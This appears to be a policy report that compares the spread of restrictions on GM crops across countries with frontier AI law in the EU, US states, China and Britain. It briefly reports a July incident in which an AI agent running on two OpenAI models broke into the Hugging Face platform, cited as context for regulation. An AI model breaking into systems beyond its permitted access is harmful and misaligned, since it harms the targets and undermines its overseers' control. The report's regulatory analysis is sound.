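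Retailers have their own reasons to keep GM ingredients out. A supermarket that brought them back would have to label them and would attract campaigners in return for a small saving, even if most customers had stopped caring. This fits Spain, where manufacturers avoid GM ingredients although surveys find little concern. American companies have been similarly cautious when people can recognise the crop on their plate. Mohorčich recounts that restaurant chains told American farmers they feared campaigns against GM french fries, and the GM potato disappeared from American fields. But retailers' caution doesn't explain why so little GM maize grows in Europe, since most maize is fed to animals and the meat carries no label.

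The first GM crops also offered shoppers no benefit. They cut farmers' costs, but the food tasted the same. Gaskell calls usefulness a precondition for support, and the 1999 survey backs this up. Only 13% of people with a settled view opposed medicines made with engineered bacteria, which use the same basic technique, because they could see what the medicines were for. The lack of benefit explains well why Europeans did not miss GM food, but it explains less about why they rejected it, since Americans benefited no more and still ate it.

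Public belief is another explanation for how long the effects lasted. In 1999, 92% of GM food's opponents and 57% of its outright supporters agreed that it was "fundamentally unnatural" even if it had benefits. Another opinion from a safety agency is unlikely to change a belief that even most supporters hold. The 2026 law is consistent with this explanation, even though it relaxes the rules for edited plants. It does so on the ground that nature or ordinary breeding could have made them, and it still keeps them out of organic farming. Legislators therefore didn't ask anyone to give up the idea that some changes to a plant are unnatural.

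The four explanations cover different parts of the system. Retailers and labels kept GM food out of shops, governments' reluctance kept GM crops out of fields, and voting rules kept the law in place. Public belief is the hardest explanation to test, because pollsters have rarely asked Europeans the same question over a long enough period.

### Are American and European rules converging?

Kenneally and O'Farrell, writing before the EU's gene-editing law was final, argue that the US and EU systems are becoming more alike. The United States passed a GM labelling law in 2016, thirteen years after the EU. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to exempt a category of gene-edited plants from GM rules, and that exemption has since become law. The exempt plants, known as Category 1, are identified by a product-based test, which is how the United States has claimed to regulate GM crops since 1986.

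The American label, however, became compulsory only in 2022. By then GM ingredients had been in most processed food for two decades and no supermarket was looking to remove them, so the rule did not have the effect of the European one it copied. American policy has not moved steadily towards a product-based test either. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted gene edits that conventional breeding could have achieved, a standard close to Europe's category 1, but a federal court struck down the exemption in December 2024.

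Europe has loosened its rules only for plants that hardly anyone grows yet. Supporters and opponents of the new law both recognize this. GMWatch, which opposes it, notes in *Review 606* that the industry has not managed to "roll back the restrictions on existing GMOs". Weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance, the traits that dominate American fields, stay under the old rules even in edited plants. In 2029 a farmer in Aragon may be able to plant edited wheat as freely as a farmer in Kansas, but planting the GM maize common in Iowa will still require approval from the European Commission, which has not cleared a GM crop for planting since 2010.

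## Where GM crops went and where restriction spread

While the EU was approving no new GM crops, farmers elsewhere nearly tripled the area they planted with them, from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to Mohorčich. The total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Europe's refusal did not stop the technology, but almost all of that land is planted with four crops: soya, maize, cotton and canola, a type of oilseed rape. Other GM crops disappeared for a decade or more, or never reached farmers, even in countries that accepted these four.

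### Who grows GM crops

| Grower | GM area in 2024 (million hectares) | Share of world total | Main GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 | 36% | Maize, soya, cotton |
| Brazil | 67.9 | 32% | Soya, maize, cotton |
| Argentina | 23.8 | 11% | Soya, maize, cotton |
| Canada | 11.7 | 6% | Canola, soya, maize |
| India | 11.2 | 5% | Cotton |
| European Union | 0.07 | 0.03% | Maize |
| All others | 19.7 | 9% | |

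The world total and the first two rows come from AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025), and the figures for Argentina and Canada come from Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. India's figure is its 2023 area, from NTT DATA Institute of Management Consulting's *遺伝子組換え作物の国別栽培状況 (2023)* (2025), reduced by the 7.1% fall reported in Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025). Counts differ somewhat between sources. For example, ISAAA (2026), which promotes agricultural biotechnology, puts the American area at 79.9 million hectares.

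ISAAA, which supports GM crops, stresses that 31 countries grow them. Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of the technology, points out that four countries have 85.2% of the GM crop area and four crops cover 99.2% of it. Both are accurate, but Inf'OGM's figures are more useful here because they show how narrow the success has been.

Little of the GM planting in the Americas was displaced from Europe. American farmers were growing GM soya before any European government tried to stop approvals, and they would probably have kept expanding whatever Europe did. European farmers who could not plant GM maize mostly kept planting ordinary maize, so that crop did not move abroad. Europe's clearest link to the American planting is animal feed, since it buys much of its soya from the Americas. But Europe grew little soya before GM varieties existed, so its rules pushed little soya farming abroad either.

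Brazil is the closest case to a test of whether a country can maintain a restriction next to a permissive neighbour. A court blocked GM soya there in 1998, and some Brazilian exporters hoped to sell conventional beans to Europe. Farmers in the south smuggled in GM seed from Argentina and planted it anyway. The government let them sell the harvest in 2003 and passed a general law on GM crops in 2005. Inf'OGM calculates that Brazil added 20.9 million hectares of GM crops between 2018 and 2024, about nine tenths of the world's growth in that period.

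### What left Europe

The best-documented move is by BASF, a German chemical company. Its GM potato had taken 13 years to win EU approval. In January 2012 it announced that it would move its plant-science headquarters from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, cutting 140 jobs in Europe, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*. Stefan Marcinowski, a board member, blamed a "lack of acceptance for this technology in many parts of Europe", quoted in Grainews' *BASF to focus plant biotech work on Americas*. Weeks later the company announced a $33 million investment at its North Carolina site (BASF (2012)).

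This meets both conditions for displacement, because activity rose elsewhere and the company itself gave the reason. But the transfer was smaller than the headlines suggested. BASF's plant scientists had worked in North Carolina since 1998, and some of the site's 780 employees researched insecticides. The company kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, according to Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012), but planned to close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012).

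BASF moved management and money to North Carolina for crops that sold in the Americas, but it stopped developing four potatoes it had designed for European fields. Three had altered starch, and the fourth, Fortuna, resisted late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. In 2013 BASF also gave up its remaining European applications for approval of potatoes (BASF (2013)). In 2016 it announced that it would cut back its plant-biotechnology sites in North America as well as Europe (BASF (2016)).

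The number of field trials is an early sign of where GM research is going, because a developer must usually grow a new plant outdoors under controlled conditions before applying to sell it. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003) reports that applications for field trials in the EU fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002. Two thirds of large agricultural companies had cancelled at least one GM project in that period.

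Trials then recovered and collapsed again. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counts 868 applications between 2002 and 2018, about half as many as in the decade before. In the last eight of those years the annual number dropped by 89%, to around ten, which implies about 90 a year at the start. The second fall began in 2010, too late for the halt to have caused it directly. Ichim mentions vandals who destroyed trial plots. Commercial prospects were also poor, since a company gains little from testing a crop it doesn't expect to be allowed to sell.

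Mitchell reports that American developers ran between 900 and 1,100 trials a year in the early 2000s, but without evidence of a rise, those numbers don't show where the work went. Better evidence comes from individual countries. Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, report that French researchers and companies moved trials to Britain or Argentina. France has had no GM trial since 2013. They also write that large German firms moved research centres out of the EU. In Italy, politicians and companies cut funding to zero, so some of that work probably ended instead of moving. Ricroch and colleagues don't say how many trials moved. They found 187 trials worldwide in 2022 and 2023, of which 31 were in Europe.

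Gene editing has slightly revived field trials in Europe. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, reports about 100 trials of edited plants since 2016. The count includes Britain, which has loosened its rules since leaving the EU.

Lubieniechi and colleagues say that the EU's share of the world's agricultural research investment fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8% in 2013, and they blame EU regulation. But the source they cite is an industry page on pesticide research, so GM rules can explain at most part of the decline. A region's share also falls when others spend more.

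### Wheat and potatoes

Restriction can spread without any new law if buyers refuse a crop. Mohorčich recounts an early example unrelated to the European halt. Chinese farmers planted virus-resistant GM tobacco in 1992, but it was gone by 1997 because American cigarette makers and other buyers feared that smokers would reject it.

Wheat is the most important case. In 1997 Monsanto, the American company that dominated GM seeds, began developing a spring wheat that tolerated its weedkiller glyphosate. Many of the North American farmers who would have grown it already planted GM maize, soya or canola, but according to Down To Earth's *Rounded up*, they worried that nobody in Europe or Japan would buy GM wheat. Conventional growers had reason to worry too, because grain from many farms travels through the same stores and ships, and a buyer who finds GM kernels in a cargo may turn away the whole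 load. In Canada, six farm and rural organisations joined consumer and health groups in 2001 to campaign against Monsanto's wheat.

Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004. In its press release (Monsanto (2004)), the company said that spring wheat area in the United States and Canada had shrunk by nearly 25% since 1997, that the product would help only some growers, and that the industry was not united behind it. It did not mention export customers. The company said its trials pointed to yields 5 to 15% higher, but it was spending less than $5 million a year of its $500 million research budget on wheat, so giving up cost it little.

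*Rejecting New Technology* (Berwald, Carter and Gruère, 2006) gives a different explanation. Monsanto had promised American growers that it would release the wheat in the United States and Canada at the same time or not at all. Canada regulates new wheat varieties strictly, while the United States hardly regulates them, so Canada's rules could block the wheat in both countries.

These accounts fit together. Fear of losing exports divided the farmers, the promise meant that resistance in one country could stop the wheat in both, and the small market gave Monsanto little reason to fight. European governments never had to rule on the wheat, because farmers' expectation that their customers would refuse it was enough to stop it.

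GM potatoes got further before they failed. Monsanto's NewLeaf potato produced its own protection against the Colorado potato beetle. North American farmers planted 1,800 acres of it in 1995 and 55,000 in 1998, but none by 2002. They stopped because fast-food chains and processors would not buy the crop, even though Idaho growers of a later version saved $141 an acre on insecticides. According to Mann, those companies singled out potatoes because most American potatoes were still conventional, so a buyer could easily avoid the GM ones, whereas GM soya was already half the American crop and went into far more foods.

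Shoppers may not have shared the companies' fears. In 1999 Monsanto sold fresh potatoes, advertised as GM, on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where pesticides washing off potato fields had killed fish. The potatoes sold out at a premium price. But in the same year McCain, the world's largest maker of frozen potato products, adopted a policy of using no GM potatoes, and the remaining market collapsed. The sales were on one island in one season, and its people had an unusual reason to want fewer insecticides, but they do show that a GM label need not put shoppers off if they can see what the crop is for.

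GM potatoes have since returned on a small scale. The American company J.R. Simplot developed one that bruises less and forms less acrylamide, a suspected carcinogen, when fried. American regulators cleared it, but McDonald's declined to use it, according to Agri Marketing's *McDonald's Rejects New GMO Potatoes, Developer J.R. Simplot Seeking Other Markets*. Some American grocers have sold it as the "White Russet", according to the Canadian campaign group CBAN. CBAN also quotes McCain confirming in 2020 that its 1999 refusal still held, so that refusal has lasted longer than the EU's halt.

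### Zambia, India and the Philippines

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified, and President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, even after Zambian scientists had toured the United States, Europe and South Africa to study the question. His government worried that the maize might harm the health of people who ate maize at almost every meal. It also worried that farmers would plant some of the kernels and that the plants would cross with local maize, putting exports to Europe at risk. Mohorčich notes that poor countries dependent on farm exports were especially sensitive to that risk.

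Trade can't fully explain why Zambia refused GM maize. Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first, but Zambia refused even milled maize, which can't be planted. Its government must also have doubted that the food was safe. European influence may still have mattered, because the controversy in Europe gave governments elsewhere a general reason for doubt. The World Food Programme found other food for Zambia, and deaths did not reach the scale some had feared. That doesn't settle whether the refusal was wise, since replacing food in a famine takes time and money.

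India accepts GM cotton but has refused GM food crops. In October 2009 its official committee on genetic engineering found an insect-resistant Bt aubergine safe and cleared it. In February 2010, after holding public meetings around the country, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed a moratorium until further studies could win public confidence. He cited opposition from state governments and doubts that scientists in India and abroad had raised about the developer's safety tests. Opponents quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024) overstate the decision by calling it a ban prompted by serious health concerns in field trials.

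Neighbouring Bangladesh then approved the aubergine in 2013, and farmers there began growing it the following year. Lubieniechi and colleagues list higher yields and less insecticide among its benefits there. This is an unusually clear case of displacement, because Bangladesh adopted the same technology after India's government had stopped it. Europe played a small part in the Indian decision, since aubergines are a local food and the pressure came mainly from Indian states, farmers and campaigners.

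In the Philippines, the courts restricted two GM crops. Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin can blind and kill young children. The government approved the rice for commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024, according to PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local variety. The same ruling stopped work on a Bt aubergine. The petitioners, led by Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, had used the writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The halt applies until safety, health and legal questions have been dealt with, according to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

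PhilRice has appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, and American agriculture officials warned that the Philippines could lose critical progress on both crops, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court's record gives little indication of how it will rule. It stopped field trials of the aubergine in 2015, then reversed itself the next year because the trial permits had expired and left it nothing to decide, as PhilRice's *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests* explains, so it never settled whether the trials had been safe. Filipino farmers grew about 620,000 hectares of GM crops in 2023, nearly all of it maize.

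### Argentina's wheat and Brazil's permission

GM wheat eventually reached farmers in Argentina. The company Bioceres, working with Argentine public researchers, developed HB4, a wheat with a sunflower gene that helps it keep growing in dry conditions. It also tolerates a weedkiller. Argentina's government approved HB4 in October 2020 but barred sales of the seed until Brazil, by far the largest buyer of Argentine wheat, had approved imports.

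The fears were the same as in 2004. Argentine grain exporters thought that customers would reject ordinary wheat as well as GM wheat, and Brazilian flour millers opposed the crop. Brazil was already the world's second-largest grower of GM crops, so its hesitation had little to do with general distrust of the technology. Wheat was different because people eat it every day as bread.

Brazil's biosafety commission approved flour made from HB4 wheat in November 2021, and Argentina lifted its condition in May 2022, 19 months after its original approval. Brazil allowed its own farmers to plant HB4 in 2023, and the United States cleared it for planting in 2024. Once Brazil, the largest customer, had agreed, the argument that exports were at risk became much weaker, and Brazil then set aside the same caution that had held Argentina back.

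Several things made this easier than in 2004. Argentina depended mainly on one buyer, while North American wheat growers sold to many, any of which could refuse. Argentina's condition was also written down, so Bioceres knew what it had to obtain and from whom. Monsanto's obstacle had been how customers were expected to react, which regulatory approval could not change. Drought tolerance also offers growers in dry regions a benefit that weedkiller tolerance did not.

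The wheat remains a minor crop. All GM crops outside the big four together covered less than 2 million hectares in 2024. The Argentine case shows that legal barriers to growing a GM crop can be removed, but not that people will want to buy it.

### What the delay cost

Lubieniechi and colleagues have gathered the largest estimates. They cite research suggesting that GM crops have achieved only a third of what they might have with better regulation. They put the extra farm revenue from GM crops since 1996 at $261 billion, little of which went to European farmers. They also cite an estimate that Europe's rejection of the crops adds 33 million tonnes a year to greenhouse gas emissions.

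All of these estimates depend on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The claim that the crops reached a third of their potential requires assumptions about how many more crops companies would have developed and how many farmers would have planted them. The emissions estimate assumes that higher European yields would have kept land in other countries from being ploughed, which is plausible, but the amount is very uncertain. The farm revenue came largely from places with different pests, so it is a poor guide to what European farmers lost.

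Their comparison of productivity is weaker. Crop productivity rose by 7% in the EU between 1995 and 2019, against 38% in the United States and 28% in Canada. They blame the EU's lack of new crop technology. But wheat is Europe's biggest crop, and no country grew GM wheat commercially in those years. European governments also cut the subsidies that had rewarded farmers for producing more. GM rules may account for some of the gap in maize, but hardly all of it.

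In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years since 2002 because Golden Rice was delayed, assuming the rice was ready by then. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, arguing that breeders still had not produced a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. The first version, published in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and one with much more appeared only in 2005. Regulation and opposition slowed the work, but so did these technical problems. The loss since the Philippine ruling of 2024 is easier to attribute to restriction, because by then the government had licensed the rice and farmers were growing it.

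Berwald and colleagues conclude that North America gave up substantial economic gains by not adopting GM wheat. Their claim is narrower and easier to accept because it concerns wheat that already existed and had been through six years of field tests. Whether growers would have come out ahead still depends on how many foreign customers would have bought their wheat elsewhere, which was never tested.

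Much of the loss from delay also arises in permissive countries. Lubieniechi and colleagues put the cost of approval for a new GM crop at more than $100 million, which only large companies can afford. Multinationals developed about nine tenths of the GM crops approved in Argentina and Canada. A company will spend that much on maize or soya, which farmers plant on tens of millions of hectares, but seldom on a vegetable. Part of the cost comes from seeking approval in every large importing market before the first sale. European rules therefore add to it, but they are not the only reason minor crops were left out.

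### Why some crops were slowed and others were not

Outside Europe, restriction hardly slowed GM soya, maize, cotton and canola, but it held back potatoes, wheat, rice and aubergines. Mohorčich observes that companies were much more likely to drop a GM crop that people eat directly than one that goes into feed or processed food. Campaigners have no recognisable product to target once a crop has become oil, starch or animal feed, whereas people easily recognise a McDonald's chip and the company selling it.

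People do eat some GM crops directly. South Africans eat porridge made from GM white maize, and Americans have eaten GM papaya since the late 1990s. The papaya saved Hawaiian growers, who had few alternatives, from a virus that was destroying their orchards. Whether objecting buyers can easily get the same thing elsewhere seems to matter as much as whether people eat the crop directly. By 1999 a company that wanted to avoid GM soya had to give up half the American crop, while one that wanted to avoid GM potatoes only had to ask its farmers not to grow them. None of the wheat crop was GM, so customers could insist on keeping it that way. GM crops that had spread before the backlash were hard to refuse, and even Europe kept importing them as feed.

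This pattern also affected which traits reached farmers. Weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance succeeded largely because they came in the big four crops. Golden Rice and the low-acrylamide potato offered consumers a benefit, which the first GM crops had not, but people eat them directly. Shoppers' indifference can't explain why they stalled, because a Philippine court stopped Golden Rice and a few large companies refused the potato before most consumers had a chance to choose.

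Some GM crop work moved to other countries, but this displacement was smaller than the spread of restriction. BASF's plant science headquarters, some French field trials and the Indian aubergine all moved across a border. The European potatoes and the North American wheat did not, and the wheat that Argentina now grows is a different product from another company. Newer food crops have done best where growers sell locally. Ghana planted its first GM crop in 2025, a cowpea that Ghanaians mostly eat themselves, so its farmers had little reason to worry about European buyers.

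## Frontier AI law in the European Union, the United States and China

Europe mostly regulated the technique used to make GM crops, while the United States mostly regulated the product. That contrast has not carried over to frontier AI. The EU and California both impose extra duties on developers based on how much computation they used to train a model. The US federal government has no comprehensive AI law, and China requires companies to register chatbots mainly because of the content the chatbots might show the public.

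### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals mostly with uses of AI. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk uses such as marking exams or sorting job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission's first draft in 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Legislators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, became popular in late 2022.

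The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers may be exempt from some of these duties.

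Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training computation suggests. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

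A voluntary code of practice spells out how to do this. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop the code, which was published in July 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. A company that signs the safety and security chapter decides in advance which levels of risk it would refuse to accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model is released. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Companies outside the code must show by other means that they comply with the law.

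Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it. But a provider that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for permission to release a model.

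In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) called the new system one of the most aggressive regulations the high-tech sector has faced. The office behind it is small: Soares reports 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In the best known incident, in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories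 complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want officials to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, which would require many more technical staff.

### What the EU revised

The Commission proposed a revision of the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The revised law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on high-risk uses would have started to apply.

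The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

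The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Both problems were real, and a company can hardly show that it meets an unfinished standard.

The revision did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while legislators were still negotiating. The final law also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises many AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

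### The United States

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the main federal rule for frontier developers. The rule, part of an order that Joe Biden signed in 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of safety tests. Congress has not replaced the rule, and the main dispute since then has been over whether states may set their own.

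California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company.

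The law does not require officials to approve models, but developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The year before, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

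The federal government has tried several times to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for Congress that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models. The University of Turku notes that the framework also discouraged creating a new federal AI regulator, so it would have removed the state rules for frontier developers without putting a comparable authority in their place.

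Later drafts offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Auditors would have examined the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The power to block models would go well beyond anything in California's law.

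The Hugging Face break-in came between the two drafts. Soares reports that American lawmakers were proposing that developers be able to shut down a model that posed a severe risk. This only loosely fits the idea that rules tighten after a shock, because Congress was already considering audits before the break-in. Neither draft had become law when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

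### China

China has no single AI law. Its central rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which seven government departments issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that a company does not release. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, officials had registered 346 services.

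A company first tests its own model against a standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Regulators then review the results and test the service themselves.

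Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and hidden data that software can read. According to the University of Turku, ten departments issued guidelines in April 2026 that require companies doing AI work to set up ethics committees. Government-organised experts must review the riskiest projects, such as systems that can influence public opinion or make decisions on their own where safety is at stake.

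These binding rules focus more on what a service does to its users and to public order than on whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 does cover such dangers, but it is voluntary.

### Britain

Britain has no law aimed at the largest models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop them, but has repeatedly put off a bill. The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 under another name, whose researchers test new models by agreement with the developers. This resembles the British habit of trusting a respected expert body, but the institute cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, whereas the HFEA can refuse a licence to an embryo laboratory.

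### What triggers a duty, and who judges the evidence

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | Training with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | Training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus revenue above $500 million | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion |
| Who judges the evidence first | The developer | The developer | The developer, then officials |
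| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a report on the model | Pass an assessment and register |
| After release | Report incidents; the Commission may investigate or restrict the model | Report incidents; the attorney general may sue | Label content; officials may order changes or suspend the service |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | Depends on other laws |

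China's system is the most precautionary of the three, since officials can stop a service from reaching the public. The EU comes next because it requires safety work before release, but its officials will often see the results only when the model goes on sale. California relies on disclosure. Journalists, competitors and lawyers can compare a developer's published plan with what the company does, but officials do not judge a model's safety in advance.

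These arrangements look much like the styles Jasanoff described. Californian developers make their claims in public, where opponents can attack them, and a court decides on penalties. The EU had hundreds of interested parties negotiate a code, much as German committees include every recognised viewpoint. But strictness depends on more than style, since California's first bill, which Newsom vetoed, relied on the same courts and would have been much stricter.

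### Why a compute threshold resembles a process rule

Like the EU's GM rules, a compute threshold depends on how a product is made, so the developers of two equally capable models can have different duties if one trained its model more efficiently. The 100-day training run calculated at the start uses more than eight times the compute of the European threshold but falls just short of California's.

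Unlike a biotechnology company, which could not avoid the GM rules by showing that its plant was harmless, an AI developer can avoid the systemic-risk duties by showing that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities. Officials can also impose the duties on a smaller model that has those capabilities. Who must provide evidence first therefore depends on how the model was made, while the final classification depends on what it can do. Europe's new exemption for gene-edited plants works in a similar way.

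Training compute is also a better guide to a model's abilities than genetic engineering is to a plant's dangers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, whereas inserting a gene can make a plant more dangerous, less dangerous or neither. Few people, if any, object to large calculations as unnatural, as many Europeans did to GM food.

Training compute becomes a less accurate guide as the technology improves. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the European threshold no longer covers only a few leading models. Better training methods also allow developers to get more ability from the same compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary, but raising it to cover only the leaders could leave out more dangerous models.

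Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further, raises a similar difficulty. The Commission treats the company as a new provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but a company could remove the model's safeguards with far less compute.

When Newsom vetoed the first Californian bill, he essentially made the argument for product-based regulation. He warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. Perhaps he accepted the threshold because the new law required much less of the companies it covered.

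China's rules for chatbots are the most product-based of the three because they depend on how a service can affect public opinion, not on how much compute its developer used.

### Regulatory style, national stories and official vocabulary

Three studies from 2026 try to explain why these laws differ. In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) compare the regulatory styles of the EU and the United States, meaning their customary ways of making and applying rules. They argue that the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive law, which makes its rules hard to adapt, while the United States legislates sector by sector and state by state, when a particular risk is plainly present. They conclude that the American approach is more stringent in practice because its rules are easier to enforce.

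This describes frontier law poorly, though it may hold for hiring software or privacy. California legislated in anticipation of catastrophes that had not happened. Its maximum penalty is far smaller than the European one, and Commission officials were questioning companies within weeks of gaining their powers. Nobody yet knows how often either government will impose a penalty. The EU adapted its law in about eight months, faster than the theory suggests.

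Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) argue in *How national narratives drive AI policy* that the stories nations tell about their identity and about what government should do with technology shape how the United States, China and the EU understand the benefits and harms of AI. They argue that these stories also make international agreement harder.

A national narrative cannot easily explain why American policy changed within days in January 2025, since the narrative presumably did not change. California and the federal government also share most of that narrative, yet California regulates frontier developers and the federal government has tried to stop it. Such narratives may limit what politicians can plausibly propose, but they leave room for opposite policies.

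Earlier research also found similar views of AI across countries and disagreement within them. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) cite a study in which policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also cite an analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which different groups had conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far the law should steer it. Their own paper compares three rival views of AI risk: that AI could end humanity, that regulation is the real danger, and that present injustices matter most. Americans hold all three, so a single national narrative can't easily explain which one shapes the law.

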